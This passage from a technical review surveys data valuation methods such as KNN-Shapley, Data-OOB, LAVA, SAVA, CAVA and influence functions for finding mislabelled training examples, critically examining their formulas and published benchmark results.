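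The proof compares two examples that are adjacent in the ranking, $i$ and $i+1$. As in the proof that clean examples rank first, the difference between their Shapley values depends only on how the utility changes when one replaces the other. No example lies between them, so each would take the same place in any subset of the other examples. If the subset already has $K$ nearer examples, neither gets a vote and the two utilities are equal. Otherwise, either one would get a vote and displace the same example, if any, so the two utilities differ by $(\mathbb{1}[y_i = y] - \mathbb{1}[y_{i+1} = y])/K$.

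The recursion also needs the probability that fewer than $K$ nearer examples are present. In a random order, an example is equally likely to take any of the $i$ places among itself and the $i-1$ nearer ones, so this probability is $\min(K,i)/i$. The recursion starts with the value of the farthest example, which votes only in subsets with fewer than $K$ other members. That covers $K$ of the $N$ possible sizes, and a correct vote adds $1/K$ each time.

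A training example's final value is its average value over all the validation examples. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, proved that for each validation example, every training example with the same label gets a higher value than every training example with a different label. The reward or penalty shrinks with distance, roughly as one over the rank. So a picture of a cat labelled "dog" loses a lot on the validation cats, which are close to it, and gains only a little on the validation dogs, which are far away. A correctly labelled dog has the opposite pattern. An example far from all the validation data gets a value near zero whatever its label, which matters for out-of-distribution data.

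Leave-one-out values are even easier to compute for this classifier, but for each validation example, only the $K$ nearest training examples can have a non-zero value. In the four-example case, the nearest one gets -1 and the rest get 0.

The slowest step is sorting the training examples by distance, which takes time proportional to $N \log N$ for each validation example. Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to 10 million examples, and it was up to a thousand times faster than estimating the same values from random orders. They also proved that if an error of $\epsilon$ is acceptable, only the nearest $\max(K, 1/\epsilon)$ examples need their values calculated, and the rest can be set to zero. Finding those neighbours with an approximate search made the calculation another 4.6 times faster on 10 million photographs. But the shortcut depends on equal votes, and if nearer neighbours get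 heavier votes, the exact algorithm from the 2019 paper takes time proportional to $N^K$.

### Standing in for another model

Distances between raw images or texts are a poor guide to whether they show the same thing, so the usual approach is to measure distances between embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for an input, and similar inputs tend to have similar embeddings. Wu and colleagues point out that the network must have been trained on a different dataset. Otherwise each training example, including the mislabelled ones, would have influenced the distances, and the value the recursion computes for it would not include that influence.

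They repeated Ghorbani and Zou's three label-flipping tests, on spam, flowers and clothing. KNN-Shapley found the flipped labels with fewer inspections than leave-one-out and both of Ghorbani and Zou's retraining-based estimates. For the clothing images, they tried embeddings from five pretrained networks and got nearly the same results. With all five, nearest-neighbour leave-one-out values did about as well as random inspection.

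KNN-Shapley approximated another model's Shapley values poorly in a test by Wu and colleagues. They took 1,000 handwritten digits, some altered to fool a classifier, and estimated Shapley values for a neural network with three hidden layers. The validation set contained only altered digits, so the altered training examples should have been the valuable ones. The rank correlation between the network's estimated values and KNN-Shapley was 0.08. Averaging the values within each of 100 percentile groups raised it to only 0.22. The gradient-based estimate did worse, with correlations of 0.024 and -0.002, and truncated Monte Carlo would have taken more than a week.

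This test may be unfair to KNN-Shapley. The reference values were estimates for a neural network, and Wang and Jia's five-run experiment showed how unstable such rankings can be. The embeddings also came from a late layer of a network, apparently the one being valued, which breaks Wu and colleagues' own rule. Even allowing for these problems, there is little reason to treat KNN-Shapley as a measurement of what each example contributes to a neural network. It finds wrong labels because they differ from the labels of nearby examples, and it would do so even if its values did not resemble the network's Shapley values.

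### Two changes to the vote

The 2019 utility divides by $K$ even when the subset has fewer than $K$ members. With $K = 5$, a subset holding a single example with the right label has a utility of 0.2, although a classifier with only that example would give that label a probability of 1. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) divide by the number of voters, $\min(K,|S|)$, and set the utility of the empty subset to $1/C$, the accuracy of guessing among $C$ classes. They call this the soft-label version. It has its own recursion, which is longer but takes the same time.

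With $K = 1$, the two utilities differ only on the empty subset, by 0.5 when there are two classes. Each of the four examples above comes first in a quarter of all orders, so its value falls by a quarter of 0.5, or 1/8. The ranking stays the same, but the farthest example, which is mislabelled, now gets -1/8 instead of 0. Under the old utility, the farthest example could never have a negative value.

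The soft-label utility is more natural, as Wang and Jia argue, but it makes little difference to finding wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, set $K$ to 5 and flagged the lowest 10% of values. The soft-label version scored slightly higher on seven datasets and tied on six, with an average F1 of 0.539 against 0.535 for the older version. When they chose the cutoff by clustering instead, the largest gain was 0.034. F1 varied far more between datasets, from 0.86 on handwritten digits to 0.18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would score 0.10.

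*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) replaces the $K$ nearest neighbours with all the training examples within a fixed distance of the validation example. These don't need to be sorted, so the computation time grows only in proportion to $N$. The main purpose of the change is privacy. An example's value depends on the rest of the dataset, so publishing it can leak information about other people's data. The threshold version makes it easier to add enough noise to hide any one person's contribution.

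Its weakness is that the fixed distance has to suit the data. In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used the default setting on nine datasets and removed all examples with negative values. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.963 to 0.664, and on CIFAR-10 the method gave no meaningful values. They suspect that the default setting was the cause.

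### Share of the vote or final answer

All the utilities so far reward an example for changing the share of correct votes. Zhang and colleagues instead use a hard-label utility, which is 1 if the correct label wins the vote and 0 if it loses or ties. An example has a non-zero marginal contribution only if its vote changes whether the correct label wins. They compute exact Banzhaf values, the plain average of an example's marginal contributions over all subsets, by counting the subsets in which this happens. The algorithm counts them without listing them, by going through the examples in order of distance and keeping a running count of how many subsets have each size and each balance of votes.

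For equal votes, the algorithm takes time proportional to $NK^2$. With one test example and a ten-hour limit, it handled a million training examples, while the exact Shapley algorithm for the same hard-label utility could not finish 10,000 in that time. The older soft-label recursion is faster than either. For weighted votes, Zhang and colleagues proved that computing the Banzhaf value exactly is as hard as some counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Their algorithm is still practical if the weights are rounded to a limited number of levels.

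They then flipped 5% of the labels in 12 datasets and looked for them among the lowest values, with $K = 5$. These are the averages of their F1 scores:

| Score | What a vote has to change | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (2019 recursion) | Share of correct votes | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | Final answer | 0.20 |
| Banzhaf value | Final answer | 0.15 |
| Random | – | 0.05 |

Changing the utility lowered the Shapley value's average score by 0.13, and switching from Shapley to Banzhaf lowered it by another 0.05. The comparison would be cleaner with a Banzhaf value for the share of correct votes, but none was tested. Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out values from gradients, averaged 0.30, close to the top.

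The exact figures deserve some caution. The published recall is always twice the precision, so Zhang and colleagues must have flagged twice as many examples as were mislabelled, although they describe flagging an equal number. A perfect detector would then score only 0.67. Every recall figure is also a multiple of 1/22, so each average seems to be based on about 22 mislabelled examples. Even so, the gap between the first row and the others is large and appears on most of the datasets.

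An example with five neighbours shows the reason for the gap. If a validation cat has four neighbours labelled "cat" and one wrongly labelled "dog", the wrong label reduces the share of correct votes from 1 to 0.8, but the answer is still "cat". A utility based on the share of correct votes therefore penalises the wrong label directly, while one based on the final answer penalises it only in subsets where the vote is close. Random flips produce mostly isolated errors, which have few such subsets because the labels around them are correct.

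Zhang and colleagues argue that such errors may not be worth an expert's time. In a second experiment, they flipped the labels of the lowest-valued examples and measured accuracy after each change. With the 2019 recursion, many of the first examples were mislabelled, but correcting them often left accuracy unchanged. With the hard-label values, accuracy rose much more, even though the examples were not necessarily mislabelled. This is a problem for data cleaning because flipping a correct label adds an error to the dataset, even if it improves accuracy on the test examples, which appear to be the same ones used to compute the values. A reviewer can use the hard-label values to find the labels that matter most for the predictions, but still has to decide whether those labels are wrong.

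### Why harmful examples can have positive values

Yang and colleagues found that flagging only examples with negative values, which are supposed to indicate harm, misses many harmful examples. They call this problem value inflation. They computed KNN-Shapley values for 10,000 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative in sentiment, and sorted them into 20 equal groups by value. They then removed one group at a time to see whether accuracy improved. There were 1,452 sentences with negative values, but another 4,548 with positive values fell in groups whose removal improved accuracy. Removing the sentences with negative values raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 0.727 to 0.816, and removing both sets raised it to 0.898.

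The utility of the empty subset is part of the explanation. A training example that is farther from every validation example than any other is useless, but the recursion still gives it $1/N$ for each validation example that shares its label. With two balanced classes, its value is $1/(2N)$, or 0.00005 for the film reviews. Yang and colleagues put the point where examples stop being harmful at 0.00014, so this credit accounts for over a third of that point's distance from zero. Wang and Jia's version removes the credit by starting from the accuracy of guessing, and with it the point fell to 0.00008. On four of the other datasets, the fall was almost exactly $1/(CN)$, as this explanation predicts.

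Yang and colleagues blame small subsets, in which a single example can matter too much. Their calibrated version is meant to use only subsets with at least $T = N - 2K$ members. In practice, the formula gives the $T$ farthest examples a value of zero and starts the usual recursion at the next one. With $K = 10$, the 20 nearest examples get exactly the values ordinary KNN-Shapley would give them if they were the whole dataset, so subsets of one or two examples still affect the values.

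In the four-example case with $K = 1$, the calibrated version keeps the two nearest examples and the values become -1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. They still add up to 0, so the calibration moves credit from distant examples to near ones without reducing the total. An example therefore has to be close to some validation data to earn a positive value. Another experiment supports this reading. Setting $T$ to 95% of the dataset should exclude small subsets just as well, but it leaves hundreds or thousands of neighbours with a value, and it brought only about a quarter of the improvement.

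The improvement itself was substantial. Yang and colleagues measured what share of the harmful part of the ranking had positive values. Averaged over nine datasets, it fell from 56% to 10%. The table shows the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier after removing examples according to each score:

| Examples removed | KNN-Shapley | Calibrated version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.829 |
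| All with negative values | 0.865 | 0.896 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Lowest 20% | 0.861 | 0.893 |
| Lowest 30% | 0.864 | 0.898 |

The calibrated version also did better when both methods removed the same number of examples, so it improved the ranking as well as the position of zero. But Yang and colleagues describe a validation set and no separate test set. If they measured accuracy on the same examples they used to compute the values, all of these gains are overstated.

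Their results also give little guidance on where to put the cutoff for wrong labels. They count an example as harmful if its group lowers the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. By that standard, 6,000 of the 10,000 film-review sentences were harmful, but it is hard to believe that most of the labels were wrong. When they flipped 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10, most of the images with flipped labels got negative values, but so did some correctly labelled ones, including dark pictures that are hard to recognise. A reviewer who checks every example with a negative value will find many of the errors and also many correct labels.

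Software for checking data still has to choose a cutoff. Cleanlab's *data_valuation* module, part of an open-source Python package, computes an approximate KNN-Shapley score from each example's 10 nearest neighbours and has a default threshold of 0.5. The documentation doesn't give the corresponding raw value. If the package rescales values from the range -1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, the threshold is a raw value of zero, with the problems just described. The documented example supplies a single labelled dataset and no validation set, so Cleanlab apparently compares each label with neighbouring labels that nobody has checked.

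## Can scores other than the Shapley value find bad examples?

Some methods find wrong labels without measuring what each example contributes to a model. One holds out an example, trains a model on the others and checks whether the model predicts the recorded label. Others compare the training set with a clean sample, or use the gradients from a single training run. These methods need far less computation than retraining on random subsets, and some find more errors. But they rely on different evidence, so they fail on different data.

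### Predicting each label from the other examples

Two years after Beta Shapley, Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, proposed a score based on bagging, a standard way of combining many simple models:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random from the $n$ training examples, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples come up several times and others not at all.
2. Train a simple model, such as a decision tree, on the drawn examples.
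3. Repeat this $B$ times. Kwon and Zou trained 800 trees, which together make up a random forest.
4. For each example, take only the models whose draw missed it. The score is the share of these models that predict its recorded label.

In symbols, with $w_{bi}$ for the number of times example $i$ came up in draw $b$ and $\hat f_b$ for the model trained on that draw,

$$\psi_i = \frac{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[w_{bi} = 0]\;\mathbb{1}[\hat f_b(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[w_{bi} = 0]}$$

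"OOB" stands for "out of bag", the usual name for examples left out of a draw. A draw leaves out a given example with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.37, so with 800 trees each example gets about 295 votes.

In the earlier case of ten nearly identical cats, one labelled "dog", the models trained without the mislabelled picture had only correct labels to learn from. They all predict "cat", so that picture scores 0. The correctly labelled pictures score about 0.999, because the wrong label rarely makes up the majority of a draw. That gap is much wider than the 0.17 between the Shapley values, but it depends on most of the labels being right. If seven of the ten labels were "dog", the wrong labels would get the high scores, while Shapley values computed with a checked validation set would still rank them last.

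Data-OOB is very close to ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other nine. Both methods compare a label with the predictions of models that were not trained on it. A bagged model is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples, against 90% in ten-fold cross-validation, so it is likely to be a little weaker. But each example gets hundreds of predictions instead of one, so examples can be ranked by how often the predictions match their labels. Repeating cross-validation with new splits would do much the same. The average Data-OOB score over the whole training set is a long-established estimate of a model's accuracy on new data.

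Data-OOB needs no validation set. It scores an example by how well the other examples predict it, rather than by what the example does for the model, so it doesn't strictly measure data value. However, Kwon and Zou prove that Data-OOB ranks one example above another if giving the first more weight would raise the out-of-bag accuracy by sufficiently more than giving the second more weight. But an example's own score is part of that accuracy, so the proof doesn't show that a low-scoring example harms predictions for other data.

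As a detector it did well. Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in 12 datasets and flagged the lower of two clusters of scores. These are the averages of their F1 results:

| Score | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.46 | not computed |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | not computed |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.35 | 0.38 |

With 1,000 training examples, Data-OOB came first on eight of the 12 datasets, and with 10,000 it came first on 11. The exception at the larger size was Covertype, where KNN-Shapley scored 0.66 and Data-OOB 0.47. The other scores were at a disadvantage because their validation sets were only a tenth the size of the training set, and accuracy on 100 examples is a coarse measure.

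The scores behind these averages vary widely. Data-OOB scored about 0.95 on a law-school dataset at both sizes, but only 0.30 and 0.33 on the jannis dataset. A logistic regression predicts little more than 72% of the test labels correctly on jannis, so the trees presumably disagree with many correct labels too. No method of this type can distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to predict.

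Most of the computing time goes into training the forest. For a million examples with 100 features, the whole procedure took less than 2.25 hours on a single processor. KNN-Shapley took 54 times as long as Data-OOB on 100,000 examples with ten features. F1 stayed stable with anywhere from 400 to 3,200 trees.

Duplicates are a more serious problem, as Kwon and Zou acknowledge. If a mislabelled example has an exact copy with the same wrong label, about 63% of the models trained without the example will have trained on the copy. Those models are likely to predict the same wrong label, so the example gets a high score. Exact duplicates are easy to remove beforehand, but near-duplicates with the same error are harder to find. Systematic errors cause a similar problem, because the models can learn the pattern and predict the wrong labels.

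### Moving the training set onto a clean one

Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, wanted values that don't depend on any particular model, so that a buyer could assess data before choosing one. They start from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Each of the $n$ training examples carries a weight of $1/n$, and each of the $m$ validation examples has room for $1/m$. A plan $\pi$ specifies how much weight moves from each training example to each validation example, and the transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

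$$\mathrm{OT} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = d(x_i, x'_j) + c\, W(y_i, y'_j)$$

The first part of the cost $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two inputs, usually measured between embeddings. The second part is the distance between their labels, $W(y, y')$, weighted by a user-chosen $c$. Labels have no natural distance, so $W(y, y')$ is itself a transport distance between all the training inputs labelled $y$ and all the validation inputs labelled $y'$.

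Suppose cat pictures are almost identical to one another, dog pictures are too, and a cat picture is 1 unit away from a dog picture. If the training set has few errors, the distance between the labels "cat" and "dog" is also about 1. A correctly labelled cat then moves almost no distance to reach a validation cat. A cat labelled "dog" has to move about 1 unit to reach any validation example, because a validation cat has a different label and a validation dog has a different picture.

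The solver that finds the cheapest plan also returns a number $f_i$ for each training example, from which Just and colleagues compute

$$v_i = f_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j$$

The score is the rate at which the transport distance rises as weight shifts from the other examples to example $i$. A high score therefore suggests a bad example, unlike a high data value. The procedure uses the training set, a clean validation set and a way to measure distances, and it requires no retraining.

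Just and colleagues justify the distance with a bound. For a model trained on the data, they show that

$$\text{validation loss} \le \text{training loss} + k\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{OT} + \text{remainder}$$

where $k$ and $\epsilon$ limit how quickly the loss and the model's output can change. The remainder is small if similar inputs nearly always have the same label in both datasets. Wrong labels break exactly that condition, so the bound tells us least about the training sets that most need cleaning. It also concerns whole datasets, and a low bound on the loss doesn't prove that a high-scoring example is bad. The case for LAVA as a detector therefore has to come from experiments.

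A practical obstacle is memory, because the solver stores a cost for every pair of examples. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2025), in *SAVA*, calculate that this takes at least 74 GB with 100,000 examples on each side and 7,450 GB with a million. Their version works in batches:

1. Split the training set and the validation set into batches, by default of 1,024 training examples.
2. Solve the transport problem for each pair of a training batch and a validation batch, keeping the distance and the examples' scores.
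3. Treat each batch as a single item, and use the distances to find the cheapest plan for moving the training batches onto the validation batches.
4. Average each example's scores over the validation batches, weighting them by how much of its own batch the plan sends to each.

The result is approximate because the plan matches batches instead of individual examples, but Kessler and colleagues found little loss of performance on small datasets. Both methods solve a smoothed version of the transport problem for speed. Kessler and colleagues also corrected a theorem in the LAVA paper, which had left out a term in the formula for recovering the unsmoothed differences between scores.

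Just and colleagues tested wrong labels, noisy inputs, two kinds of deliberate attack and data irrelevant to the task. Kessler and colleagues repeated the first four on CIFAR-10, with up to 50,000 training images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some images and gives them a chosen label, so that the model learns to associate the patch with that label. The poisoning attack makes subtle changes to images so that the trained model misclassifies a particular target. The comparison included two gradient methods, influence functions and TracIn, which are explained below:

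| Corruption | Share of images | Detected well | Detected poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 30% | SAVA, KNN-Shapley, Data-OOB, influence functions | TracIn |
| Noise added to the image | 30% | SAVA; KNN-Shapley and Data-OOB less well | Influence functions, TracIn |
| Backdoor | 10% | SAVA, KNN-Shapley | Data-OOB, influence functions, TracIn |
| Poisoning | 10% | SAVA | KNN-Shapley, Data-OOB, influence functions, TracIn |

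SAVA was not clearly better at finding wrong labels than methods that need less compute. It works best on corruptions that change the image, which put an example far from the validation data even if its label is right. Data-OOB probably misses backdoors for the same reason it misses duplicates, since other images with the patch train the models to predict the attacker's label.

Kessler and colleagues measured the share of corrupted images among the worst-ranked quarter of the dataset. They write that several methods found all the wrong labels this way, but that quarter contains only 12,500 of the 50,000 images, and 15,000 images had wrong labels, so no method could have found more than 83% of them.

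A larger concern is the source of the embeddings. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026) report in *CAVA* that the CIFAR-10 network released with LAVA was trained on the correct labels of the images to be checked, although the LAVA paper says it was trained on the validation set. The network classifies 99.87% of those images correctly, so distances measured with it already reflect most of the correct labels, which nobody cleaning a real dataset would have. Any CIFAR-10 result that relies on this network is therefore an upper limit on what the method can do.

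SAVA has also been tested on Clothing1M, a real noisy dataset of more than a million web images in 14 classes. Removing the worst-ranked images raised a classifier's accuracy from 67.6% to 70.0% at best, while random removal made no difference. That supports the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't show how many of the removed images had wrong labels.

### Using the gradients from one training run

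A gradient records how the loss on an example would change if we adjusted each of the model's parameters slightly. Influence functions use gradients to estimate what removing an example would do, without actually retraining. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. Removing example $z_j$ upsets this balance, and the parameters have to shift by roughly $H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_j)$ to restore it. Here $\nabla \ell(z_j)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z_j$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradients of the validation examples gives the estimated change in validation loss:

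$$I(z_j) = \sum_{z \in V} \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_j)$$

A negative score means that the loss would fall without the example, so the example is harmful. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the formula but also treats examples with negative scores as harmful, and the two conventions can't both hold.

This estimates the leave-one-out value, with loss in place of accuracy. Using loss probably helps, because removing one example can alter the loss slightly even when every prediction stays the same. Most of the computation comes from the Hessian, which has $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million parameters, so in practice researchers approximate its inverse. The derivation also assumes a loss surface with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. The simplest form of TracIn leaves out the Hessian and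 multiplies the two gradients directly.

Self-influence replaces the validation examples with the training example itself, and so needs no validation set:

$$S(z_j) = \nabla \ell(z_j)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_j)$$

Self-influence estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if that example were missing from training. The model would still get a correctly labelled cat right, because many other cat examples support the label. If a cat is labelled "dog", that example may be the only evidence for its label, so removing it would sharply increase the model's loss on it. High self-influence is therefore a sign of a possible error.

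For logistic regression, self-influence without the Hessian is the squared length of the gradient, which equals $(1-p)^2$ times the squared length of the input, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label. If two inputs have the same length, a wrong label with $p = 0.05$ scores 361 times as high as a correct one with $p = 0.95$, because the factors are 0.9025 and 0.0025. Self-influence here measures little more than the model's lack of confidence in the label.

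The same formula shows that the score can fail in two ways. First, an unusual but correct example also scores high, because it has a low $p$ or little support from other examples. Second, a large neural network may eventually memorise a wrong label. Once $p$ reaches 0.99, the gradient is almost zero, and the mislabelled example scores no higher than any other unless the Hessian or gradients from earlier in training compensate.

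Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, tested self-influence on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10% of the labels corrupted. They compared TracIn with TRAK, which compresses the gradients and includes an approximation of the Hessian. They also tried giving each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight. They learned these weights from 1,000 separate images, without using any information about which labels were wrong, by making the highest-ranked training examples for each image stand out more clearly from the rest. The results are AUROC:

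| Score | ResNet-18, unweighted | ResNet-18, weighted | ViT-B/16, unweighted | ViT-B/16, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The weights helped in every case, but the choice of network mattered more. Unweighted TracIn was hardly better than guessing on ResNet-18, an older type of image network, but it was useful on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Someone who computes self-influence on a single model can't easily tell whether the score is useful for that model.

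Chhabra and colleagues avoid the Hessian in another way. In the influence formula, the validation gradients and the Hessian are the same for every training example, and only the example's own gradient varies. They also expect harmful examples to be a small minority, so they run a standard outlier detector on the training examples' gradients, remove a fixed number of outliers, and retrain. One detector they use is an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Another flags the longest gradients, which amounts to self-influence without the Hessian.

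The paper presents the method as a hypothesis, and its reasoning has a gap. The influence formula divides gradients into a helpful side and a harmful side, but an outlier can lie far out on either. The method could therefore also flag an unusually helpful example.

Their first neural-network test used 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabelled. The isolation forest classified 96% of the points correctly as mislabelled or not, and flagging the points with long gradients got 98%. An influence function with the exact Hessian and one version of self-influence each got 90%, and the other methods got 82%. Flagging nothing would have got 92%. If each method flagged 25 points, which fits most of the scores, those at 82% caught none of the wrong labels. The ordinary influence functions were also at a disadvantage, because Chhabra and colleagues computed them on the training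 set instead of a validation set. The training gradients of a fully trained model add up to zero, so the first factor in the formula nearly vanishes and leaves mostly numerical noise.

Better detection did not always give a better model. Removing the examples flagged by the isolation forest raised test accuracy from 90% to 96%. Removing the examples with the longest gradients lowered it to 87%, even though gradient length detected bad examples more accurately. The test set had only 100 points, so the drop was only three predictions.

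The method did slightly better than most alternatives on real errors. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain labels from paid online annotators. Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the images and retrained. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, accuracy rose from 82.27% to 84.20% with the best of their detectors, and to 83.65% when they removed the images whose labels a model had the least confidence in. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy rose from 57.36% to 61.40% with the best detector and to 60.51% with the confidence method. In the noisiest case, removing 5% of the images could eliminate at most an eighth of the wrong labels. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing how much to remove is an unsolved problem.

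### When the ranking runs backwards

All these scores assume that an unexpected label is more likely to be wrong. Mai and colleagues studied datasets with complementary labels, where this assumption can fail. A complementary label names a class the image does *not* belong to. Annotators often find it easier to rule out "truck" than to decide between a ship and an aeroplane in fog. The label is wrong if it names the true class, as when an annotator marks a truck "not a truck".

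Existing software would store that label as "truck". The mistaken labels are then the only ones that match the image. They also agree perfectly with a clean validation set of ordinary labels, and KNN-Shapley gives them the highest values.

LAVA's behaviour is less predictable, because its label distance depends on which images carry each label. With $M$ equally common classes and an error rate of $\eta$, a share $\eta$ of the images stored as "truck" really are trucks. If annotators otherwise choose at random among the wrong classes, each other class makes up $(1-\eta)/(M-1)$ of the group. Mai and colleagues show that the label distance then has an effective weight proportional to

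$$\alpha(\eta) = \frac{M\eta - 1}{M - 1}$$

The result is exact when the label distance compares the averages of the two groups, and the same change of sign appeared with the distance used in practice. With ten classes and 25% errors, the "truck" group contains 25% trucks and about 8% of each other class. The group resembles real trucks more than anything else, so the mistaken labels have the lowest transport cost, and a search for examples with unusually low transport cost finds them. At 10% errors, every class has an equal share of every group, so the labels carry no information and no score based on the transport problem can do better than chance. At 4% errors, trucks are the rarest class in the "truck" group and the mistaken labels have the highest transport cost, so the same search discards valid labels and keeps the errors.

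Mai and colleagues measured AUROC with each score read in the direction that should put errors last. The two right-hand columns use real annotations:

| Score | 10 classes, 5% errors | 10 classes, 15% errors | 20 classes, 5% errors | 10 classes, 3.98% real errors | 20 classes, 2.32% real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA, applied in batches | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Data-OOB | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
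| KNN-Shapley | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CAVA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Data-OOB reverses in the opposite direction from LAVA. Its models learn from the complementary labels, so at low error rates they rarely predict "truck" for a truck and correctly give the mistaken label a low score. Above $1/M$ they predict "truck" more often than any other label. An AUROC near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so someone who knew about the reversal could invert it. For KNN-Shapley that would work in every column. For LAVA and Data-OOB it requires knowing whether the error rate is above or below $1/M$, which is usually unknown.

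These results use embeddings from networks trained on the correct labels. With embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, LAVA still reversed on random errors at a 2% error rate, with an AUROC of 0.34, and was at chance (0.50) at 10%. On the real annotations, it scored 0.76 with ten classes and 0.62 with 20, better than chance even though the error rates were well below $1/M$. Reversal is therefore a real risk, but the error rate alone doesn't determine whether it happens. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the real annotations, because annotators don't choose among the wrong classes at random.

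CAVA changes both the label cost and the score. The label cost is now 0 if the stored label matches the validation image's class and 1 if it doesn't, so the composition of the noisy groups no longer matters. The score is the cost of moving an image with its stored label minus the lowest cost with any other label. An unusual image would raise both costs, so the subtraction cancels that effect. A score above zero means that another label is more likely than the stored one, so the annotator probably made a mistake. The cutoff stays at zero whatever the error rate.

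In effect, this is a classifier built from the clean validation images. Mai and colleagues removed the part of the score that comes from solving the transport problem, leaving a simple comparison with nearby validation images, and AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 on any dataset. They conclude that a fitted classifier detects the errors equally well. When they removed 80% of the validation images in five of the ten classes, the transport version's AUROC fell to 0.920 while the simple comparison's stayed at 0.985, because transport forces images into the wrong classes to make the proportions match.

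The share of flags that are right depends on the classifier's error rate $e$. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' labels, precision is

$$\frac{\eta(1-e)}{\eta(1-e) + (1-\eta)\,e/(M-1)}$$

With ten classes, 4% annotation errors and a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, this comes to 77%. The real ten-class annotations with CLIP embeddings are close to this case, and CAVA achieved a precision of 87% and a recall of 86% on them. With a network trained only on the clean validation images, precision fell to 53% and recall to 67%.

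## How accurately do the scores find wrong labels?

When researchers flip labels at random, the best detectors find most of them. They miss more of the errors that human annotators make. Several well-known data values do no better than guessing, even on random flips. Most tests on realistic errors leave out the Shapley value and related values, so much of the evidence on these errors comes from detectors that don't compute data values.

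### Eleven data values in one test

Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of data values for their OpenDataVal benchmark. They used six tabular datasets, two text datasets and the CIFAR-10 photographs, and replaced the raw text and images with embeddings from pretrained networks. Each test had 100 validation examples and 1,000 training examples, with 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training labels flipped. They computed values with eleven methods, using logistic regression wherever a method needed a model. For each method, they split the values into two clusters with k-means and flagged the examples in the lower cluster as mislabelled. They repeated every test 50 times.

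The methods fell into three groups:

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Clearly best | Data-OOB |
| Better than guessing | KNN-Shapley, Shapley value, Beta Shapley, DVRL |
| About the same as guessing | Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, average marginal effect, an influence score based on retraining, LAVA, volume-based Shapley |

On the physics dataset MiniBooNE, with 20% of labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random values scored 0.29. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.65 would mean that for every 200 wrong labels, Data-OOB flagged 130 and missed 70, and also flagged 70 correct labels. The pattern was similar on most of the other datasets. It also held on four datasets when Jiang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a decision tree or a support vector machine.

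The three Shapley-type scores in the middle group performed about equally well. KNN-Shapley was among the fastest methods in the test, while the Shapley value and Beta Shapley were the slowest, so there was little reason to use those two. DVRL, the other method in that group, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that weights each training example, with a reward for weights that produce an accurate model on the validation set. Its results varied a lot with the choice of model.

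The methods in the bottom group fail for different reasons. Volume-based Shapley measures only how much an example adds to the spread of the inputs, so it can't detect a flipped label. Jiang and colleagues think the average marginal effect does poorly because the regression that produces it sets many values to exactly zero.

Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and the influence score all rely on large subsets. With 1,000 training examples, leave-one-out adds an example to the other 999, Data Banzhaf mostly uses subsets of about 500, and the influence score uses subsets of exactly 700. In Kwon and Zou's plots, the harm from a wrong label had largely faded once subsets reached 150 examples. The influence score in this benchmark is the average accuracy of models trained with an example minus that of models trained without it. Because this differs from the gradient-based score described earlier, its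 failure is not evidence against the gradient methods.

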